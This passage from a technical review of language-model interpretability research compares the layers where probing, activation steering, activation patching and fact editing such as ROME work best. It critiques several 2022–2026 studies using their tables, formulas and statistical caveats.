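| Phi-4-Multimodal (32) | 15 (0.48) | 25 (0.81) | 0.55 |
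| MiniCPM-o 4.5 (36) | 19 (0.54) | 10 (0.29) | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing a layer by probe accuracy is a mistake, and that steering works best in the same narrow band of layers in every model. They attribute the band to a stage at which the model has formed the concept but not yet selected a word. The data support a weaker version of these conclusions.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised the rated probability of joy by 0.549. Steering only layer 27, where probing worked best, raised it by 0.021, about as much as a random vector did. Part of this 26-fold gap comes from steering four layers instead of one. Steering layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27.

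The factor of seven between layers 18 and 27 is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from −0.004 to 0.313 for layer 18 and from −0.078 to 0.128 for layer 27. Because the smaller effect could be zero, the ratio could be almost anything. The full scan is better evidence because it used 100 texts per condition instead of 30. It found an effect of 0.194 at layer 18 and almost none from layer 25 on. Layer 27 is also a poor place to steer, regardless of what a probe finds there, because it is the last layer and no later layer can respond to the vector.

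The probing results also need careful interpretation, because Wang and colleagues trained their probes on sound or images and tested them on text. Their best probing layer is therefore the one where emotion probes transfer best between media, and a probe trained and tested on text could be most accurate at a different layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, transfer accuracy has already reached 95% of its maximum at layer 20, the best layer for steering. Choosing the earliest layer within 5% of the best accuracy would therefore have identified this layer.

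Wang and colleagues decided in advance to count either a correlation below 0.30 between the two curves or peaks at least five layers apart as a dissociation. All three models had peaks that far apart, but none had a correlation that low. The distance between peaks is the weaker test if one of the curves is flat, because its peak can then fall almost anywhere, and two layers drawn at random from 28 are at least five apart about 70% of the time. The correlations of 0.36 to 0.55 suggest that probe accuracy carries some information about where to steer. Bourrel and colleagues found a less consistent relationship in speech models, with a rank correlation of 0.00 for sex in one model and 0.64 for age in another, although their steering effects were so small that noise could have changed which layers appeared best.

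The narrow band could also be a coincidence. It runs from 0.48 to 0.74, a quarter of the model's depth, and three layers drawn at random from the middle half of a model would fall within a range this narrow about half the time. One of the three models may not belong in the comparison. When Wang and colleagues steered four layers of MiniCPM-o toward joy, including layer 18, the effect was 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122. If joy hardly responds to steering in this model, the peak at layer 19 may be noise. The comparison would then rest on two models, whose best layers are a quarter of the depth apart.

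The results for Qwen2.5-Omni on its own are more informative. Its best layers were 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for sadness. Its language model derives from Qwen2.5 and has 28 layers, like the model in which Raj found that layers 17 to 19 were best for seven behaviors. Raj used multiple-choice questions and raw coefficients, while Wang and colleagues rated free text and equalized relative strength. Because the methods differ so much, the similar results are probably not a coincidence. They strengthen claim (a), at least for models of this family, and make it unlikely that the late band in Qwen2.5 comes from raw coefficients.

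Most of that support comes from the results for joy. The peak effects for anger and sadness were only 0.079 and 0.040. Wang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.5, rate texts from the four-layer setup. In those ratings, the effect of steering was 0.246 for joy but about 0.02 each for anger and sadness.

### A flat curve has no reliable peak

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured both curves at ten depths in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They tested two concepts: truthfulness, using answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen text that has the concept above a randomly chosen one that lacks it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

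Probe AUROC rose quickly over the first layers, then varied by at most 0.04 from 3/8 of the depth upward for any model and concept. Steering effects varied far more between layers. The table shows six of the ten layers in Llama, all steered with the difference of means at a relative strength of 0.10. The truthfulness effect is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. The sentiment effect is the change in the log-odds of a positive rather than a negative next word.

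| Layer | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 0.974 | 1.065 |
| 24 | 0.939 | 0.041 | 0.963 | 0.974 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Flatness makes "the best probing layer" unstable. Near its peak at layer $\ell^*$, a smooth accuracy curve looks roughly like

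$$A(\ell) \approx A_{\max} - c\,(\ell - \ell^*)^2$$

If the measurement error is about $\varepsilon$, any layer within about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/c}$ of the true peak can have the highest measured score. A curve 100 times flatter therefore leaves a range of candidates ten times wider. For truthfulness in Llama, the 95% interval for AUROC at the best layer, 14, runs from 0.952 to 0.968. All the tested layers from 12 to 18 have an AUROC in that interval, but the steering effect falls from 0.427 to 0.117 across those layers.

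For a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a question, the best probing layer in Llama was layer 28, with an AUROC of 0.921. Layer 14 reached 0.915, and the intervals overlap, so another sample of questions could easily move the peak by half the model's depth. Wang and colleagues find best probing layers at relative depths of 0.29, 0.81 and 1.00, but this spread may partly reflect probes performing about equally well at many layers rather than real differences between models.

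Choosing the layer with the highest probe AUROC would still have worked fairly well here. Across the six combinations of model and concept, that layer gave between 68% and 94% of the largest steering effect at any tested depth. But layers with almost the same AUROC can have very different steering effects. For truthfulness in Gemma, going from layer 24 to layer 27 lowers AUROC by only 0.007 but cuts the steering effect from 0.381 to 0.046.

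Layers 10 and 28 of Llama are almost equally good for reading truthfulness, but steering has about forty times as much effect at layer 10. A poor choice of direction at layer 28 explains little of this difference, since even the best direction Sadeghi and Becker found there had about an eighth of the effect of the best one at layer 10. The difference must come mainly from how the rest of the model processes the added vector.

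The same scan counts against claim (a). Steering worked best for truthfulness at relative depths of 0.32 to 0.45, but for sentiment it worked best at 0.51 in Gemma and at 0.90, the deepest layer tested, in the other two models. Part of this difference may come from how the two concepts were scored. The sentiment score depends only on the next word, which again favors late layers, while the truthfulness score covers whole answers. A fair test would score both concepts the same way.

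*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports similar difficulties in diffusion language models, which gradually fill in or correct a whole text instead of adding one token at a time. In one model, probe accuracy plateaued, so it couldn't be used to choose a layer. In another, MDLM, probe accuracy peaked at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In a third, SEDD, layers 8 to 10 were best for both. The paper suggests that the training objective may determine whether the best layers for probing and steering coincide, but a comparison of two models that may differ in other ways can't establish that.

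### Reading and steering favor different directions

Comparisons of layers usually change the direction as well. The probe uses whichever direction separates the examples best, while the steering vector is a difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker separated the two choices by testing a whole range of directions at the same layer:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula gives the probe $(1, 16)$ from the two-feature example. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction turns toward the difference of means, $(1, 1)$. At $\lambda = 1$, the direction classifies 90% of the texts correctly, and adding a vector of length 1 along it raises $x_1$ by 0.47. Both values lie between those for the probe and the difference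 of means.

They used each direction both as a probe and as a steering vector. For steering, they adjusted the coefficient until every direction changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount. This kept a direction from seeming better at steering merely because it disturbed the model more.

At the main layer of each model, a little before the middle, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the difference of means did not steer at all. In Gemma, the difference of means for truthfulness was almost useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.596, but it steered nearly as well as any direction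 tested.

How much the choice of direction matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probing direction had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, and a direction between them was 27 to 56% stronger than the difference of means. But the sentiment probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

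Their probes come from a formula, and trained probes may behave differently. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes detected deception and high-stakes situations better than the difference of means but steered them worse. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed, apparently in part because of the data. The difference of means is therefore a good default for steering, with exceptions.

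Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred differences of means kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, which was a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. The two percentages measure different things, and an AUROC close to its ceiling hides losses, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it is real, directions for reading a concept transfer between models better than directions for changing it. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for layers, with steering more consistent across models than probing.

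Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, avoid the mismatch of directions by measuring how well the examples separate along the steering vector itself. They project each activation onto that vector to get a score $s$, and compute

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean}(s^+) - \text{mean}(s^-)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{var}(s^+) + \text{var}(s^-)\right)}}$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of examples with and without the behavior. They tested layers 10 to 31 of three models on five of the behaviors that Raj used. On multiple-choice questions, the layer with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 83% of the improvement at the best layer.

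In free text, the result depended on which tokens the vector came from. The median was 89% when Hundia and colleagues averaged over the whole response and 80% when they used the last token of the prompt, but only 33% when they used the last token of the response. Steering at each of the three layers with the highest $d'$ and keeping the best layer raised these medians to 90–100%.

These results contradict a blanket rule against choosing layers by how well they separate the examples. But Hundia and colleagues compare $d'$ only with the best layer and with no steering, so they do not show that choosing layers by $d'$ is much better than using the same layer every time. In the middle of a model, several neighboring layers often steer almost equally well, so always choosing layer 14, for example, might also preserve much of the improvement.

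## What patching shows about depth

Activation patching changes a model's activations, whereas probe accuracy and $d'$ only describe them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, calls causal methods like patching the gold standard for localization. Patching is still an imperfect guide to where steering will work, because the two methods make different changes and their best layers can differ for reasons unrelated to the concept.

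### One fact, three runs

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a version of patching for facts. Causal tracing needs three runs of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the experimenter saves every token's vector at every layer. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the answer "Seattle" then has a probability of 0.923. In the altered run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. The third run begins with the same noise, but at one layer the experimenter overwrites one token's vector with the saved one and lets the later layers finish. If the probability rises to, say, 0.40, the copied vector has restored this share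 of the original output:

$$R = \frac{0.40 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} \approx 0.43$$

A second ordinary prompt can replace the noise, as in the example of the first steps and the funeral. *PatchLens* (2026) pairs the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that people also call patching causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

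Each copied vector gives one number, so repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map, with 252 cells for a nine-token prompt in a 28-layer model. Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2-XL. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector for the subject's last token at layer 15, about a third of the way up, recovered 8.7 of those points. The other region with a large effect was the last token of the prompt in the last layers.

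The early region depends mainly on feed-forward networks. Restoring their outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues held the later feed-forward outputs at that token at their noisy values, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher layers still did. So a low layer can have a strong effect because its vector is the input to a later step, even if the model doesn't retrieve the fact at that layer.

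The layers where patching works differ between the subject token and the last token because attention has to carry the information from one to the other before the model can answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a Llama model answered questions about weekdays. Patching the token that named the day stopped working after layers 15 to 17, which suggests that layer 18 copies the day to the last token. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found an early region of layers at the last subject token and a late one at the answer position in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and two diffusion language models. The general pattern thus holds across several model families, but the best depth for patching depends on which token one patches.

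### Why the last-token curve always ends high

Many experimenters copy only the last token's vector and plot the effect against depth. Both ends of that curve are known in advance. The last token of the prompt, "of", is the same in both runs, so copying its embedding changes nothing and $R = 0$. After the last layer, the next word depends only on this vector, so copying it reproduces the clean output exactly and $R = 1$.

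The effect of patching doesn't have to rise smoothly from the first layer to the last, but it will normally be largest at or near the last layer. The effect of steering isn't guaranteed to peak there. So finding that patching peaks at layer 31 and steering at layer 13 doesn't show a gap between where a model uses a concept and where one can change it.

The place where the curve rises is more informative than its peak:

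$$\Delta R_\ell = R_\ell - R_{\ell-1}$$

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) uses patching recovery to choose where to look for the relevant attention heads in a task in which a model compares numbers. Recovery increased most at layer 20, from 0.09 to 0.55, so the study looks for the heads in that layer. A large increase at one layer means that decisive information reaches the last token there, but it doesn't show that adding a vector at that layer will steer the model well.

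If the experimenter instead copies the vectors of all tokens at once, $R$ is 1 at every layer, because those vectors are the only connection between layers. A patching curve varies with depth only because the experimenter leaves some tokens unpatched.

The same reasoning explains a result in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). In a Qwen and a Llama model, replacing the last token's vector at a single layer had almost no effect, but replacing it after every remaining layer produced the target answer on all 64 test prompts. The second result was guaranteed, since the replacements include the one after the last layer. The single-layer result was not guaranteed, so it is evidence about the tested layer.

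Flat curves also occur in practice and are hard to interpret. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching single layers had an average effect near zero at all depths of Llama 2 13B, but restored roughly the full effect at every layer of StableLM-2 1.6B. According to the paper, its data cannot distinguish processing spread over many layers from a local process that the method missed.

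### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used their map to decide where to change a model's weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix of a feed-forward network as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key $k_*$ comes from the last subject token. ROME searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model put the Space Needle in Paris, for example, and then changes the matrix so that

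$$\hat{W} k_* = v_*$$

with as little effect as possible on other keys. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm the map.

Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact is easier to edit at the layers where tracing finds it. They edited 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly, changing each fact separately at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. They then compared this score with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer, which they measured by copying the feed-forward outputs of five neighboring layers at a time.

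At the sixth layer, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages make the result look stronger than it is. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from that layer's failure, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. Across all these conditions, layer alone explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when they made the task as similar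 to tracing as possible, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, but even there tracing added only about 3 points.

Noise in the tracing results could hide part of a real relationship. If $\rho_T$ and $\rho_E$ are the reliabilities of the tracing effect and the edit score, the correlation one observes is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_T \, \rho_E}$$

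*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives some reason to think that $\rho_T$ is low. It traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layers 16, 12 and 20 with three different phrasings. This is only one example, and unreliable measurements would not turn a strong positive correlation into a slightly negative one. Unreliability would also be a good reason not to use tracing to choose an editing layer.

Hase and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Since the stream accumulates information gradually, an edit at one layer may override what five or ten others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact. On this view, tracing correctly identifies where a fact enters the stream in an ordinary run, but choosing a layer to edit requires knowing where a new fact can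 enter. The evidence covers short factual prompts in two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2-XL.

Facts that tracing places at different depths can all be edited at the same layer, as we would expect if editability depends on where the edit is made rather than on the fact. But editing works at almost every other layer too, so the control point is a large part of the model rather than a narrow band of layers.

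Tracing seems to identify the best token to edit more reliably than the best layer. Park and Jo edited 500 facts at once, varying the token and the layer. In the two diffusion models, edits worked best at the last subject token, where tracing had also found its early region, and much worse at tokens after the subject. The best layers only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so they chose their layers by testing edits directly.

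Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed how much the apparent importance of a location depends on the quality of the intervention. They repeated the truthfulness experiment of inference-time intervention on Alpaca 7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. When they steered with differences of means, the 16 heads with the most accurate probes worked much better than 16 random heads. When they instead trained the intervention at each set of heads to favor true answers, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the output matrices of all the attention layers. They also trained interventions at 24 random heads, one head at a time. Five of these matched that level, and none of the five heads had a high probe accuracy.

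A ranking of sites based on differences of means may therefore partly reflect how well that method suits each site. ROME also optimizes its value for the layer it edits, which may be why it succeeds at almost every layer. But it fails at the last layer, so optimization doesn't make all sites equally effective.

### One task vector, added at every layer

Patching can also help to build a steering vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts with several examples of a task, such as words paired with their antonyms, followed by a new word. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer clear. During a run on the shuffled prompt, they replaced the output of one attention head with its average output $\bar{a}$ on intact prompts and measured the change in the probability of the right answer $y$:

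$$\text{effect} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled}, \, a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled})$$

A head's output is only one of the terms added to the residual stream, so patching a head does not automatically have a larger effect in later layers. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues selected the 10 heads, out of 448, with the largest average effect across all tasks. Most were in the early-middle layers. They then summed these heads' average outputs on a task to get that task's function vector.

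They then gave the model a new word without any examples and added the function vector to the last token about a third of the way through the layers. This raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B, counting only questions the model could answer when it saw ten examples. In GPT-J, adding the average of the whole last-token vector instead raised accuracy to only 9.5%. Patching had evidently helped to separate the task from the other information in the stream.

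Adding the vector at one layer at a time worked well in early and middle layers, but results dropped sharply in late ones. This pattern held for most tasks and for models from 6 to 70 billion parameters. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) inserted its own kind of task vector at each layer and also found that results varied by layer in a similar way across model sizes.

This is cleaner evidence about layers than a scan with differences of means, which builds a new vector at every layer. Here the vector stays the same, so the late drop cannot come from a worse vector. The drop could still come partly from the vector being weaker relative to the stream, if the stream gets longer with depth. The tasks are fairly diverse, including capital cities, French translation and plurals, which supports claim (a). But all of them call for a short answer. The same ten heads also supply every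 vector, which may be why the effect of depth is similar across tasks.

### Choosing heads by their effect on whole responses

Facts and antonyms have one-word answers. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, extend patching to longer responses. For each of three tasks they wrote 50 pairs of prompts, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and saved the model's response to each. They then ran the prose prompt, replaced one attention head's output $z$ with its output from the verse prompt, and computed

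$$\text{IE} = \log P(\text{verse response}) - \log P(\text{prose response})$$

A head gets a high score if copying its output makes the whole saved poem more likely relative to the prose. The other two tasks were inducing refusals and reducing sycophancy. For each task, the researchers steered the highest-ranked heads in Qwen1.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and SOLAR 10.7B, and compared them with heads chosen by probes or at random. A response counted as a success only if a language model judged it fully on target, relevant and fluent.

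Across 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, the average success rate was 0.40 for heads chosen by patching, 0.34 for those chosen by probes and 0.27 for random heads. A faster approximation, which estimates the effect of patching from gradients, also reached 0.40. Averaging the published results separately for each steering method shows that the advantage of patching differs between methods.

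| Steering method | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the difference of means | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Replace with the scaled mean | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Trained intervention | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

With the difference of means, patching beat probes in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. With the other two methods, patching's average advantage over probes was only 0.02.

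Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe their results as stronger than those of Hase and colleagues, for whom localization did not help. The findings are compatible because the two groups asked different questions. Hase and colleagues asked whether differences between individual facts predict the best layer for editing each one, using edits they optimized at every layer. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues looked for heads that matter on average for a task, and localization helped them most with an unoptimized vector. It helped only a little with the trained intervention, which fits what Wang and Veitch found.

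The second method in the table overwrites a head's output much as patching does, but it hardly beats probes. This is evidence against the explanation that patching predicts steering here because both change the same heads in nearly the same way. If that were the reason, the second method should benefit most.

At a favorable steering strength, the choice of heads can matter little, though the averages don't show this. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues induced refusals in Qwen by steering 5% of the heads, the best success rate was 0.90 for heads chosen by patching, 0.56 for those chosen by probes and 0.68 for random heads. With 10% of the heads, random ones reached 0.94, the same rate as steering all heads at the lowest strength. Patching found smaller sets of heads that worked, but other sets could work too. On prompts from other datasets, steering succeeded 40 to 80% of the time for refusal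 but only 10 to 30% for sycophancy. Because the ranking covers heads from all layers, these success rates don't show whether the best heads lie in a common band of layers.

### Both methods in the same models

Few researchers have run patching and steering over the same layers in several model families. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, comes closest, with 12 tasks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Nadaf reports that the best patching layers overlap substantially with the best steering layers. The study's other results contradict this for the instruction-tuned Llama, where patching peaked at layers 24 to 32 but steering worked best around layer 5 for capital cities and layer 14 for past tenses. In the base Llama, patching peaked at layers 12 to 18 across all tasks, which is closer to the best steering layer for antonyms, an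 average of 11. As with other patching curves, some of the late peaks may only reflect how close the copied state is to the output.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, patched prompts about good and bad news in one small Llama and two small Qwen models. The effect of patching peaked at 53 to 66% of depth for good news and at 14 to 27% for bad news. Venkatesh steered only at the layer chosen from the patching results, so the experiment cannot show whether another layer would have worked better. If the patching peaks were also the best steering depths, they would be strong evidence against a common control point.

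The early peak for bad news also needs checking. Venkatesh scores each output by how much it favors positive words over negative ones, and defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in that score. Bad news should lower the score, so the definition, taken literally, would select the layer where patching had the least effect. That layer is likely to be early if only the last token changes.

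Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) compare the two kinds of change more directly in *Human Interventions as Labels*. They studied whether agents from five model families ask a needless question or act on a clear request. At the last token of the prompt, they set the stream's component along a probe's direction to a chosen value and changed nothing else. Setting it to its average in runs where the model acted, which is much like patching that one component, turned only 12 to 20% of the needless questions into actions in four families, and 75% in the fifth. Pushing it further, by the full distance between the averages for asking and acting, changed 72 to 100%. Random directions changed at most one case in 74.

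A change of natural size can therefore have little effect even when a larger change at the same site and along the same direction nearly always works. So a weak patching effect at a layer does not prove that steering there will fail. The best depth in this experiment ranged from 55% to 81% of the way through the model across the five families, so the results do not support a shared relative depth.

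Zavattari and colleagues then trained small changes to the weights within the effective band of layers. In Qwen2.5 3B, this reliably worked better than fine-tuning on the same corrections without restricting the layers. In three other families, unrestricted fine-tuning did better, and in Phi-4 the outcome varied between runs. The rule they had written in advance to predict which models would benefit failed on the first new family, and a revised version also failed.

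## The interval between forming a concept and choosing a word

One proposed explanation for control points is timing. A steering vector taken from a very early layer contains little about the concept, because the model has not formed it yet. In very late layers, the model has already chosen its next word, and few layers remain to respond to a change. Steering would work best in the layers between. If a model forms many concepts at about the same depth, the best layers for steering them would cluster.

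The idea fits a common picture of how transformers use their depth. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighboring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. From these and other measurements, they proposed that a model first combines neighboring tokens into words and names, then builds features of the text. About halfway through, it starts to turn those features into predictions, which it sharpens in the last layers. During the feature-building stage, probes become much more accurate, but the model's provisional next word hardly gets closer to the final one. According to Lad and colleagues, the layers that worked best in earlier steering and patching experiments on sentiment and truth fall in this stage, though they warn that the stages overlap.

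### When the emotion word becomes readable

Wang and colleagues tested the timing in Qwen2.5-Omni with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to the stream at an intermediate layer:

$$z_\ell = W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here norm is the model's final normalization, and $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so $z_\ell$ contains a score for every token. The token with the highest score is the one the model would choose if it stopped at layer $\ell$.

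Wang and colleagues ran 30 prompts for each of joy, anger and sadness, and noted the first layer at which the emotion word was among the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The median over the 90 runs was layer 23. Up to layer 22, the word's median rank was on the order of 10,000. At layer 23, it rose to first or second. In the same model, steering had worked best around layer 19, and the probe had reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20. They conclude that steering works while the emotion's representation is stable but the model has not yet chosen a word.

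They had written down three hypotheses in advance, and two of them held.

| Hypothesis | Layers | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| The word appears before probe accuracy levels off | 23 and 20 | no |
| Steering peaks within four layers of the word's appearance | 19 and 23 | yes |
| Probe accuracy levels off before the word appears | 20 and 23 | yes |

Two of the three hypotheses held, but this is limited support. The first and third are opposites, so one of them had to hold unless the two layers were the same. The second held with no margin, since layers 19 and 23 are exactly four apart. The steering peak is also uncertain by about a layer. At a relative strength of 0.08, it was at layer 18, which would have made the second hypothesis fail. At 0.12, it was at layer 20, the same layer where probe accuracy leveled off.

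The layer at which the emotion word becomes readable, 23, depends on the lens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) use a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, instead of the plain logit lens because intermediate layers may represent a word along different directions than the last layer does. Billa compared the two lenses in three small models and found that answers became readable two to five layers earlier with the tuned lens. A shift of that size in Qwen2.5-Omni would make the emotion word readable somewhere in layers 18 to 21, around the steering peak. The three events might then no longer appear in sequence.

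A joyful text need not contain the word "joy", so it is also unclear what the appearance of that word tells us about such a text. During steering, Qwen2.5-Omni wrote up to 80 tokens per response, generating each in a separate pass through the layers. Gupta and colleagues found that articles, prepositions and punctuation tend to become the top prediction at earlier layers than nouns and verbs do, so the wording of a response is probably not fixed at any single layer.

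Steering fails at layer 27 because the joy vector there doesn't point strongly enough toward cheerful words. Wang and colleagues instead say that the model has already chosen a word by that layer, so steering can no longer change the scores. This can't be quite right, because Wang and Koehn's vectors did change a model's answers at its last layer.

### A formula with two thresholds

Wang and colleagues also turned the idea into a formula for the effect of steering at layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers:

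$$\text{effect}_\ell \propto \max(0,\; p_\ell - \theta) \times \max(0,\; (L-1) - \ell - \tau)$$

Here $p_\ell$ is probe accuracy, and the first factor is the amount by which it exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The second factor is the number of layers remaining minus a minimum $\tau$. The first factor usually grows with depth and the second shrinks, so their product peaks at an intermediate layer.

In a hypothetical 28-layer model, probe accuracy is 0.62 at layer 20. With $\theta = 0.40$ and $\tau = 0$, the predicted effect at that layer is $(0.62 - 0.40) \times (27 - 20) = 1.54$, in arbitrary units. The table repeats this calculation for other layers and thresholds.

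| Layer | Probe accuracy | $\theta = 0.20$ | $\theta = 0.40$ | $\theta = 0.60$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.50 | **3.30** | 1.10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 2.94 | **1.54** | 0.14 |
| 24 | 0.66 | 1.38 | 0.78 | **0.18** |
| 27 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same probe curve gives a peak at layer 16, 20 or 24, depending on $\theta$. Raising $\tau$ moves the peak the other way, toward earlier layers. Wang and colleagues searched for the best pair of thresholds separately for each model.

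| Model | $\theta$ | $\tau$ | Predicted peak | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The prediction is exact for Qwen2.5-Omni, one layer off for Phi-4 and nine layers off for MiniCPM-o. This is a weak test, because each model has two adjustable numbers and only one peak to match. Even so, the errors add up to ten layers, the same total as for a simpler rule that uses one number for all three models, a relative depth of 0.6, and gives layers 16, 19 and 21.

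No choice of thresholds would have corrected the formula's prediction for MiniCPM-o, because the formula can never put the steering peak after the probing peak. Probe accuracy in this model is highest at layer 10. At every later layer, accuracy is no higher and fewer layers remain, so the product is smaller. Wang and colleagues suggest a missing third factor, a depth below which steering fails in a given model even if the information is present. Such a factor could fit any peak unless they can measure it independently. The measured peak may also be noise, because steering hardly worked in this model.

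The fits also make implausible predictions away from the peak. With $\tau = 14$, the formula predicts no effect in Phi-4 from layer 17 on, so the predicted peak is the last layer with any effect. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probe accuracy averaged about 0.56 for transfer from sound and images to text. If that is the curve's maximum, accuracy was below 0.54 at every layer before 20, and the formula predicts that steering fails at all of those layers. But steering toward joy worked best at layer 18. A better test would compare the whole predicted curve with the measured one, or fit the thresholds on joy and use them to predict the best layer for anger.

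### Answers that steer only in late layers

The timing is different in Billa's experiments on one-word answers, which used five types of prompt: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as opposites and plurals, and analogies. For each layer, Billa measured how often the logit lens ranked the right answer first. Guessing among the roughly 256,000 tokens would score almost zero.

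In Gemma 2 2B, this logit-lens accuracy was zero from layer 0 to layer 15 for all five types, and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The table shows the results for arithmetic. Its last column comes from a more flexible probe, which uses a small neural network to correct the stream before it reaches the model's output layer.

| Layer | Logit-lens accuracy | Flexible probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
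| 18 | 0.000 | 0.880 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.898 |
| 21 | 0.264 | 0.874 |
| 22 | 0.545 | 0.904 |
| 23 | 0.686 | 0.886 |
| 25 | 0.573 | 0.850 |

For sequences, the gap between the two measures is much larger. The flexible probe was right 91% of the time at layer 5, but the logit lens didn't exceed 10% accuracy until layer 19. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B show the same pattern, with logit-lens accuracy near zero for the first 70 to 80% of the layers.

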